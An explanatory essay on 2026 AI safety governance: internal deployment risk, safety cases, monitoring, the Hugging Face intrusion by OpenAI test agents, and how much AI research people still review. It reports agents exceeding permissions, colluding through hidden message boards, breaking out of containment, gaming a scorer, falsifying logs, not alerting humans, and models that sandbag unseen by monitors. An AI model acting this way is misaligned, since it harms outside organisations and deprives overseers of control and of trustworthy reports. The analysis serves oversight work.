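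In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) described how the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off, which Mint explained as a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its permissions.

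Jain also said that development had to be safe inside the company, but that OpenAI had "an extremely high bar" for what it shipped to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A lower bar for internal use makes sense for an ordinary product, since employees are fewer and easier to supervise than the public. It doesn't make sense for a system that does AI research, because internal use of such a system is more dangerous than its release.

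### Danger before release

METR argued in January 2025 that testing AI systems just before release is not enough, because a powerful system can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, a few employees may use it for their own ends, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps even during training. Tests before release suit products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR compared powerful AI with dangerous pathogens, which researchers must secure long before anyone puts them to use. It still considered tests before release necessary, but wanted developers to test earlier, forecast the next model's abilities, and protect people who report problems.

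*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that built them. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company that automates their work can gain a lead and use it to pull further ahead. It may then prefer to keep its best system rather than sell it, in which case a check at release would never happen.

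Their main fear was "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals of its own. If a company unknowingly delegated its AI research to such a system, the system could gain access and computing power while influencing its successors. If it also replaced the safety researchers, nobody would be left to notice. They also feared that a company could acquire enormous power without the public or the government knowing.

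They recommended that companies:

- test for scheming before internal use;
- limit who may use the strongest systems, and for what;
- set up a technical team and an oversight board for internal deployment;
- share test results with selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins;
- plan with governments for emergencies.

Stix and colleagues admitted that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their models internally, so in 2025 their case rested mostly on reasoning. Two incidents in 2026 supported their claim that danger can arise before release. A long-running model got round its restrictions in internal use, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. A power to halt releases could not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) called the most significant test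 so far of OpenAI's oversight arrangements.

The evidence for scheming is much weaker. OpenAI's long-running model pursued the tasks people had given it, and in one published example it openly explained that it was working around a scanner. A system that hid its intentions would be harder to detect.

OpenAI drew a different lesson, that no set of tests can anticipate everything and that limited, monitored use finds what tests miss. This is compatible with METR's argument if the company treats internal use as a stage with its own entry requirements. Until recently, OpenAI did so only in part. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied the company's process for managing catastrophic risks to released models, but to internal ones only "in some cases". The disagreement is about whether the company will be able to survive and correct the first serious failure. That has been possible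 with the failures so far, but there might not be a second attempt with a seed AI.

### Checks before internal use, and safety cases for training

Companies have begun to add checks at the earlier steps. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of an early version of Mythos Preview before letting its staff use it widely, which it had not done for earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. A day is a very short time to judge a system that may then work on company code for months. Both checks also come after most of the training.

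OpenAI has proposed safety cases that cover training itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces these structured arguments to industries where failures can kill people. Britain, for example, required them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to show that the platform is safe enough, whereas NASA's managers expected the Challenger engineers to show that the launch was unsafe.

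A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case completed a year earlier had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

OpenAI's proposal of 29 September covers reinforcement learning. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains, the argument for a training run would have three parts:

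1. Training does not reward bad behaviour. Developers remove tasks that a model can cheat on, and penalise cheating when they find it.
2. A model that misbehaves anyway cannot get out. Developers have other AI models attack the closed environment to find its weak points.
3. Someone notices an attempt and stops the run. Monitors watch live, and the developer keeps records that nobody can alter.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they could not yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines did not cover internal use, but *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November every research job that used AI agents had to be linked to an approved safety case. A system called Control Room blocks unauthorised jobs and can cut off a running one within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

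Stating such claims is useful partly because events can show them to be false. In August OpenAI expected staff to pause a run if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. Control Room makes the final step faster, but its 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system has decided to stop the job.

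METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness in the monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told the two organisations it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Before their review, OpenAI could have written and approved a safety case stating in good faith, but wrongly, that its monitoring was complete.

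### A model that recognises tests

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would misbehave if it could get away with it, and that a trustworthy model passes the tests 99% of the time. If an untrustworthy model passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance from 10% to about 1%. But if an untrustworthy model can usually recognise a test, and so passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. Repeating similar tests at the next stage would hardly help, because the model would recognise those too.

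OpenAI's results for Astra suggest this is a practical worry. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. The tests measured what Astra can do on instruction, and OpenAI found it better behaved than Sol overall. Even so, reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct is weaker evidence of good behaviour when it comes from Astra than when it comes from Sol.

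Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate above which it cannot progress further. This would catch a model that writes down its suspicions. A model that learned not to mention them would score better, so the measured rate could fall even if the problem got worse. The guidelines partly address this by keeping a model's reasoning hidden from the automated graders that reward it, so that training does not teach the model to write reasoning that earns higher grades.

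Containment is the most reliable part of the safety case here because it works whether or not the model is honest. But OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for holes in it, and a model that can underperform without being detected could also find a hole and not report it. People, or models from a different developer, should therefore also try to break the containment.

Real use provides evidence of how a model behaves in a setting where it is less likely to act as if it is being tested. But the company gets this evidence only after it has begun using the model, so the first internal uses should be ones where misbehaviour would do little damage. Designing the next model should come late in the sequence, even though it offers the greatest commercial reward.

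### A rival who skips a stage

Reviewing each stage takes time that a rival may not spend. If a developer has a two-month lead and spends three weeks reviewing each stage, a rival that works at the same pace but skips the reviews will overtake it during the third one. Something similar happened in 2019, though with far less at stake, when two Brown graduates released a replica of GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its staged release.

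Laboratories followed the NIH guidelines more reliably because most depended on the same funder. Even so, in 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although most said they followed them.

OpenAI complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It proposed shared capability limits that a company could exceed only after showing adequate safeguards. It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, to help decide when a model had reached a limit.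 But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A rival could exceed the limit even if its reported figures indicated that it had not.

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements. In June, however, the company had proposed that the US government's testing body should evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions, without the power to approve or block a deployment (thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Under that arrangement, a rival could receive a bad report and still deploy its model.

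Competitors can see when a developer skips the public stages, but it can skip the check before internal use in secret. Competitors who suspect that it has done so may shorten their own checks, whether or not they are right.

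## Incident reports from 2026

Outsiders rarely see how an AI company behaves before it releases a model, but an accident that affects someone else can force the company to explain itself. This happened several times in 2026, after AI agents entered systems that nobody had authorised them to use. The resulting reports show who noticed the intrusions, how long it took to stop the agents and what the companies changed.

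### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent tries to break into a target program through one stated flaw. The agents were meant to work separately in a closed environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI had authorised them to attack only their targets. It had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the agents' full ability. The agents found one another, worked together and broke into the AI model host Hugging Face.

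OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity in the incident to an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. In effect, OpenAI had given persistent agents work that many of them could finish only by cheating.

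Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the company's failure to act on earlier signals. There were at least three:

- In late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
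- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and told its supplier about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI staff had received an alert and traced it to the right test two weeks before the intrusion. The report does not explain why they let the run continue. They may have come to accept such breaches as normal (the "normalisation of deviance"), or the staff on call may have been unsure whether they could stop another team's work. A clearer weakness of the July response is that all the fixes OpenAI lists were to software, although the incident had also shown what its models would do.

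The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that some outside process ended them, but METR could not establish what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

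Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, while agents were attacking its internal systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had lost, and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

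OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened. But it took 11 days to notice that its agents had escaped, while Hugging Face took about two days to shut them out of its systems.

### Where METR's account differs

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading about 1,300 agent transcripts and a record of over 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that alerted one. Developers therefore can't count on their agents to report one another.

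OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents carried out the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents wanted to find the solutions to their tasks, as Fortune (2026) had also reported in July. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, this was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' records. These percentages are rough because an AI system classified the motives and METR had no time to check the results closely. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not remove the main reason for the attack.

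The accounts also differ on whether the agents damaged the evidence. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found that agents had falsified some recorded command results in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the cases it found were small and obvious tests. The two statements may concern different records, but METR's finding is worrying for any investigation because agents that falsified more of a transcript would be harder to catch.

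OpenAI called the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The scale was unusual, but the behaviour was less so. OpenAI's own review found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the research model, and several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI already had evidence of this trend in its records but measured it only after the attack.

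METR's independence had limits. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It wrote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

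The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

METR's report is good evidence about what the agents did, but OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings was outside its scope. Nearly everything known about the decisions of 27 June and 5 July therefore comes from OpenAI.

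### Other incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations. Anthropic had authorised the tests, but mistakes in the set-up let the models reach real systems. The earliest evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem with models from both companies. It had authorised them to attack a practice network, but they also acted on real accounts and services outside it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one case involving an OpenAI model, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. OpenAI reported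 that the institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

Some organisations waited much longer to hear about activity on their systems. On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report 84 days later, on 10 September. During such a delay, the affected organisation cannot check its records while they are fresh or warn anyone whose data may be at risk.

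OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that agents searching US federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that some agents had found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education, and others had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Neither case appeared to expose private information, and OpenAI warned the agencies. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

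Google and Meta each had an incident at the same testing contractor. Counting the two as independent failures would overstate the evidence about Google and Meta and understate the evidence about the contractor. A fix at one developer may also leave the others exposed. A contractor that works for several developers should have to tell all of them about an incident, including those whose models were not involved.

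### Detecting and stopping

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation. The monitoring had previously focused on employees' use of its models for coding. OpenAI now summons staff at any hour for severe alerts, and they have 30 minutes from then to dismiss the alert or pause the activity. OpenAI also began building tools to halt all tests of one kind at once, and promised to define who may pause or end a run.

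Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the 30-minute rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, though its designers knew by then what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

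The configuration error of 20 September tested the new system. The alert came after 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing the model's activity three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If the alert counted as severe, the 30-minute rule should have ended the run about two hours earlier.

Detection worked well in this case. Halving the time to the first alert would have saved OpenAI seven or eight minutes, whereas halving the time between human review and shutdown would have saved more than an hour. In July, the agents were out for 11 days before the alarm and less than six hours after it, so better detection would have saved far more time than a faster response. Within two months, slow response had replaced slow detection as the main weakness.

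A company that reports only how fast it detects incidents leaves out how long it then takes to stop the run. It should also publish when a person first saw the alert, when someone decided to stop the run and when the run stopped. A long wait before the decision suggests that staff lack authority or clear rules. If the delay comes after the decision, the company needs better tools.

### The pauses and how they ended

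On 25 July, Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts thought OpenAI's own safety rules might already have required a pause. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that day. It had also paused other work in which its most capable models could run code. The August restrictions on training ended after OpenAI tightened security and monitoring.

Anthropic at first took a different position, saying on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month it had disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This does not contradict its earlier statement, because Anthropic could suspend its most dangerous work without pausing the models.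 The external evaluations had let models reach real organisations, but halting them also removed one of the ways outsiders could find out what the models could do.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. The company halted other training of its most capable models, as well as tests and internal work in which they used tools. Condon reported that the decision came hours after the disclosure about government websites, but the pause seems to have started earlier. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts its start at about 20 September. A model in training reached the internet that day, so that incident seems the more likely trigger.

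OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline environments and tests in which the company's strongest models attacked them. The attacking agents found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it restarted training. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a modest claim, because the route that agents took in July was not trivial either.

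The pauses show that a leading company will accept delays after an incident, even with rivals close behind. They are weaker evidence that it will wait until the problem is solved, because OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided for itself when it had met them. The public did not learn of the October restart until three weeks later. A condition that outsiders could check would be better. For example, OpenAI could hold unannounced drills and restart training only after its staff had stopped every practice run within 30 minutes.

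### What the reports leave out

A company that writes its own incident report decides where the account begins and which decisions to explain. OpenAI's report is unusually frank about the warnings the company missed, but it does not identify who made the June decision or what that person knew. The Decoder reported in July that METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A government body with legal powers, such as the US Federal Trade Commission in its inquiry into AI companies, may be able to demand records that a company would not volunteer.

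The published cases are also only those that somebody noticed. The Straits Times reported that, after July, OpenAI searched its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Those organisations would probably have heard nothing if the Hugging Face attack had not prompted the search. Even that attack might have stayed unexplained if the agents had not then attacked OpenAI's own systems and set off the alarm there.

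This gap matters most for seed AI. Hugging Face could detect the intruder in its servers, but if agents changed a company's training data or weakened the tests for its next model, no outsider would be able to notice. The 2026 reports therefore mostly cover agents that crossed a company's outer boundary, and include little about harmful changes inside it.

Incident counts are hard to interpret for the same reason. If a company has 100 incidents in one year and detects 20% of them, then has 60 the next year and detects 50%, it will report 20 incidents the first year and 30 the second, even though its systems became safer. Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5's larger share of the 19 actions at the UK institute could mean that it behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, or that the institute tested it more.

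Companies could make their incident counts more useful by also publishing how many agent runs they monitored and what share of deliberately planted violations their monitors caught. Readers could then at least estimate whether a rise in reports came from worse behaviour or better detection.

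## Measurements of how much AI research people still review

Harmful changes inside an AI company may never appear in an incident report, so outsiders also need to know how closely people follow AI agents' ordinary work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for Apollo Research, gathers what the companies had published about this by November. It uses "handoff" to mean people transferring AI research work, its review and the decisions about it to AI agents.

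### Work, review and decisions

People have handed more of the research work itself to AI than of the reviewing or decision-making. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase in November 2026, and OpenAI's research staff used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures measure volume, and nobody knows how closely volume tracks research progress. AI monitors now do most of the reviewing and pass a few cases on to people. People have handed over decisions the least, and still choose the broad research directions and approve expensive or dangerous steps, such as large training runs.

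Companies have a strong incentive to keep handing work to agents. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and agents learn to do 90 days' worth of it almost instantly. The project now takes 10 days. If agents then learn to do half of the remaining work, it takes five, so handing off another 5% of the original work doubles the speed. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and a competitor could gain a lead by cutting that wait.

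Pistillo and colleagues share the concern raised in Apollo's 2025 report on internal deployment that a company will unknowingly give this work to agents with harmful goals. They cite standard alignment tests that failed to distinguish ordinary models from some that researchers had trained to misbehave.

Anthropic measures its own handoff of AI research to AI on a scale of automation levels proposed by Epoch AI, a research group. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a task under close direction, and people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At AL4, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results.

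Anthropic rated more than 90% of its AI research and development at AL3 or above. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the 26% partly reflects Claude's judgement of its own contribution. The line between AL3 and AL4 also depends on how closely a person directed the work, which is hard to tell from a record.

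Pistillo and colleagues treat the 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI. The definition of AL4 does not support this, because people still approve the results. The same report also says that people still make the most consequential decisions. The figure does suggest that agents now make many smaller choices about how to reach a goal.

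It is also weak evidence about when handoff will be complete. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. But the February and August figures fit very different curves. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which often describes how a technology spreads, reaches about 92%. Even full automation would not complete the handoff as Pistillo and colleagues define it, since people could keep the authority to approve or refuse.

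### About 50 transcripts a week

The Apollo report estimates how little agent activity people check for safety, using three figures that Anthropic published. A transcript here is the record of one agent's session.

| Quantity | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that AI monitors flag each week | about 100,000 | Anthropic |
| Share of all transcripts flagged | 1 or 2 in 1,000 | Anthropic |
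| Transcripts that people review each week | about 50 | Anthropic |
| All transcripts each week | 50–100 million | inferred |
| Share of all transcripts that people review | 0.00005–0.0001% | inferred |
| Share of flagged transcripts that people review | 0.05% | inferred |

If one to two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, 100,000 flags correspond to between 50 million and 100 million transcripts. People therefore review between one in a million and one in two million of them.

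The inferred figures are rough. Anthropic's numbers come from two documents, which may describe different periods, and the flagging rate covers only the company's most-used internal platform. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues use a much more cautious figure of less than 0.01%. They also infer from OpenAI's reporting that its monitors sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review.

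The estimate also counts only dedicated safety review. An engineer who asks an agent for code may read the result, but the 50 does not include that reading. So the figure does not mean that people look at only one in a million of Claude's outputs.

Oversight can still be good when people read only a small share of transcripts, if monitors choose those transcripts well. Suppose 50 million transcripts contain 40 serious cases. Someone who read 50 transcripts at random each week would expect to find one case in about 480 years. If monitors and filters put 36 of the 40 cases among the 50 transcripts that people read, reviewers could catch nearly all the cases with the same amount of reading.

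The quality of the selection matters far more than the number of transcripts. At Anthropic, AI systems filter and summarise the flags before people see any, and the company says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures whether the system is very efficient or misses most of what matters.

Pistillo and colleagues also consider a sudden incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, reviewing them all would take 100 weeks, or almost two years. They accept that a company could review flags faster in an emergency. If 20 people each read 25 transcripts a day, they would finish in ten days.

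A bigger problem with the example is that the two-year backlog would arise only if all 5,000 flags survived the filters. Anthropic's monitors already raise about 100,000 flags a week, so another 5,000 would be a 5% increase, and the filters would discard nearly all of them. Reviewers also don't need to read every flag before stopping a run, since one clear case may be enough. The more likely danger is that the filters discard the one important flag.

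### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

If agents that do more of the research also speed up progress, people have less time to check each new model. METR staff studied this from inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

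The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of code changes, staff surveys and internal analyses. It also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

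The result depends on how METR analysed the data, and other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4, which may mean that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

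METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the newer, unreleased models METR included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training finished between July and October. Anyone who tracks only released models will notice a change of pace late.

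However, there are too few models to determine the shape of the curve. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted the data quite well. The exercise was informal and done with Claude's help, but the fit is a reasonable alternative, and it still includes a substantial acceleration after the jump.

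METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, accounting for 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. The 80% is a judgement, because nobody has measured how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI over the same period.

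The more direct evidence on AI's contribution is poor. In informal polls in October, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents put little effort into them and individual productivity gains don't equal the company's overall gain. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed questions.

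Experiments have found much smaller effects, though with older tools. METR (2026) reported in February that early-2025 AI had made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to complete their tasks. In a later test, developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both results could have been due to chance. The true benefit may have been larger, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

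Counting code gives another estimate. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded from standard economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. His conclusion assumes a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

The METR team that studied Anthropic also disagreed internally. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the project's staff thought the pace of research had about doubled. METR might have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because progress was unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. It might also have underestimated the acceleration if further automation was already speeding research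 up again.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped partway through the study.

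Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his statement that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. He promised a report within weeks on how fast Anthropic was progressing and where it stood against its safety framework.

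His argument about rivals is reasonable, but it does not explain withholding the full version from a government agency bound to secrecy. It is also hard to guess whether the redactions make progress look faster or slower, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might attract investors as well as worry regulators.

Comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* shows what outside access can add. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's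 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling in the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, went further and thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has said only that it may cross it soon.

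Whether the threshold has been met depends on whether the doubling must come from AI alone. On METR's central figures, total progress had roughly doubled, but AI's share of the increase would bring it only to about 1.7 times its earlier level. A measurement with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 cannot show when a company passes exactly two. A company could instead take the precautions once the upper end of the range passes two.

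### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

If AI research doubles in pace, it won't necessarily go on to triple or quadruple. The feedback sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. Tom Cunningham, who contributed to METR's assessment, and his colleagues address this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

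Suppose, for example, that researchers take four months to double the efficiency of their AI software, and each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If each doubling lets them work twice as fast, the next one takes three months (4 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the one after that takes two and a quarter. If each doubling lets them work only 1.2 times as fast, the next one takes five months and later ones take longer still. In the fast case, an endless series of doublings would fit within 16 months of the start, so something the example leaves out, such as a shortage of computing power, would have to slow it down.

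METR's figure of 1.9 shows that progress has sped up, but it measures neither of these two quantities, and the speedup could happen once and then level off. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of any that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked.

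### Measures that companies could publish

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards body to decide which figures companies must report on handoff. They would start with automation levels for each kind of task, because an average doesn't show how automation is distributed. If Claude leads 26% of the work, it may lead about a quarter of every project, or all of one project in four. In the second case, people already do little more than approve the results of whole lines of research. Companies would also report how much computing power agents can use for experiments without human approval. A company could make that figure look low by having one employee approve every request automatically.

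Their most useful proposal is to plant flaws, such as a hidden weakness in a code change, and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Medical laboratories in the United States have to pass a similar test, using samples whose results the regulator already knows. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors this way, so it has an interest in recommending such tests. No company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

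Testing the monitors alone can greatly overstate how many flaws the whole system catches. If monitors flag 90% of flaws, the filters pass half of those to people, and people recognise 80% of the flaws they see, the system catches only 36%.

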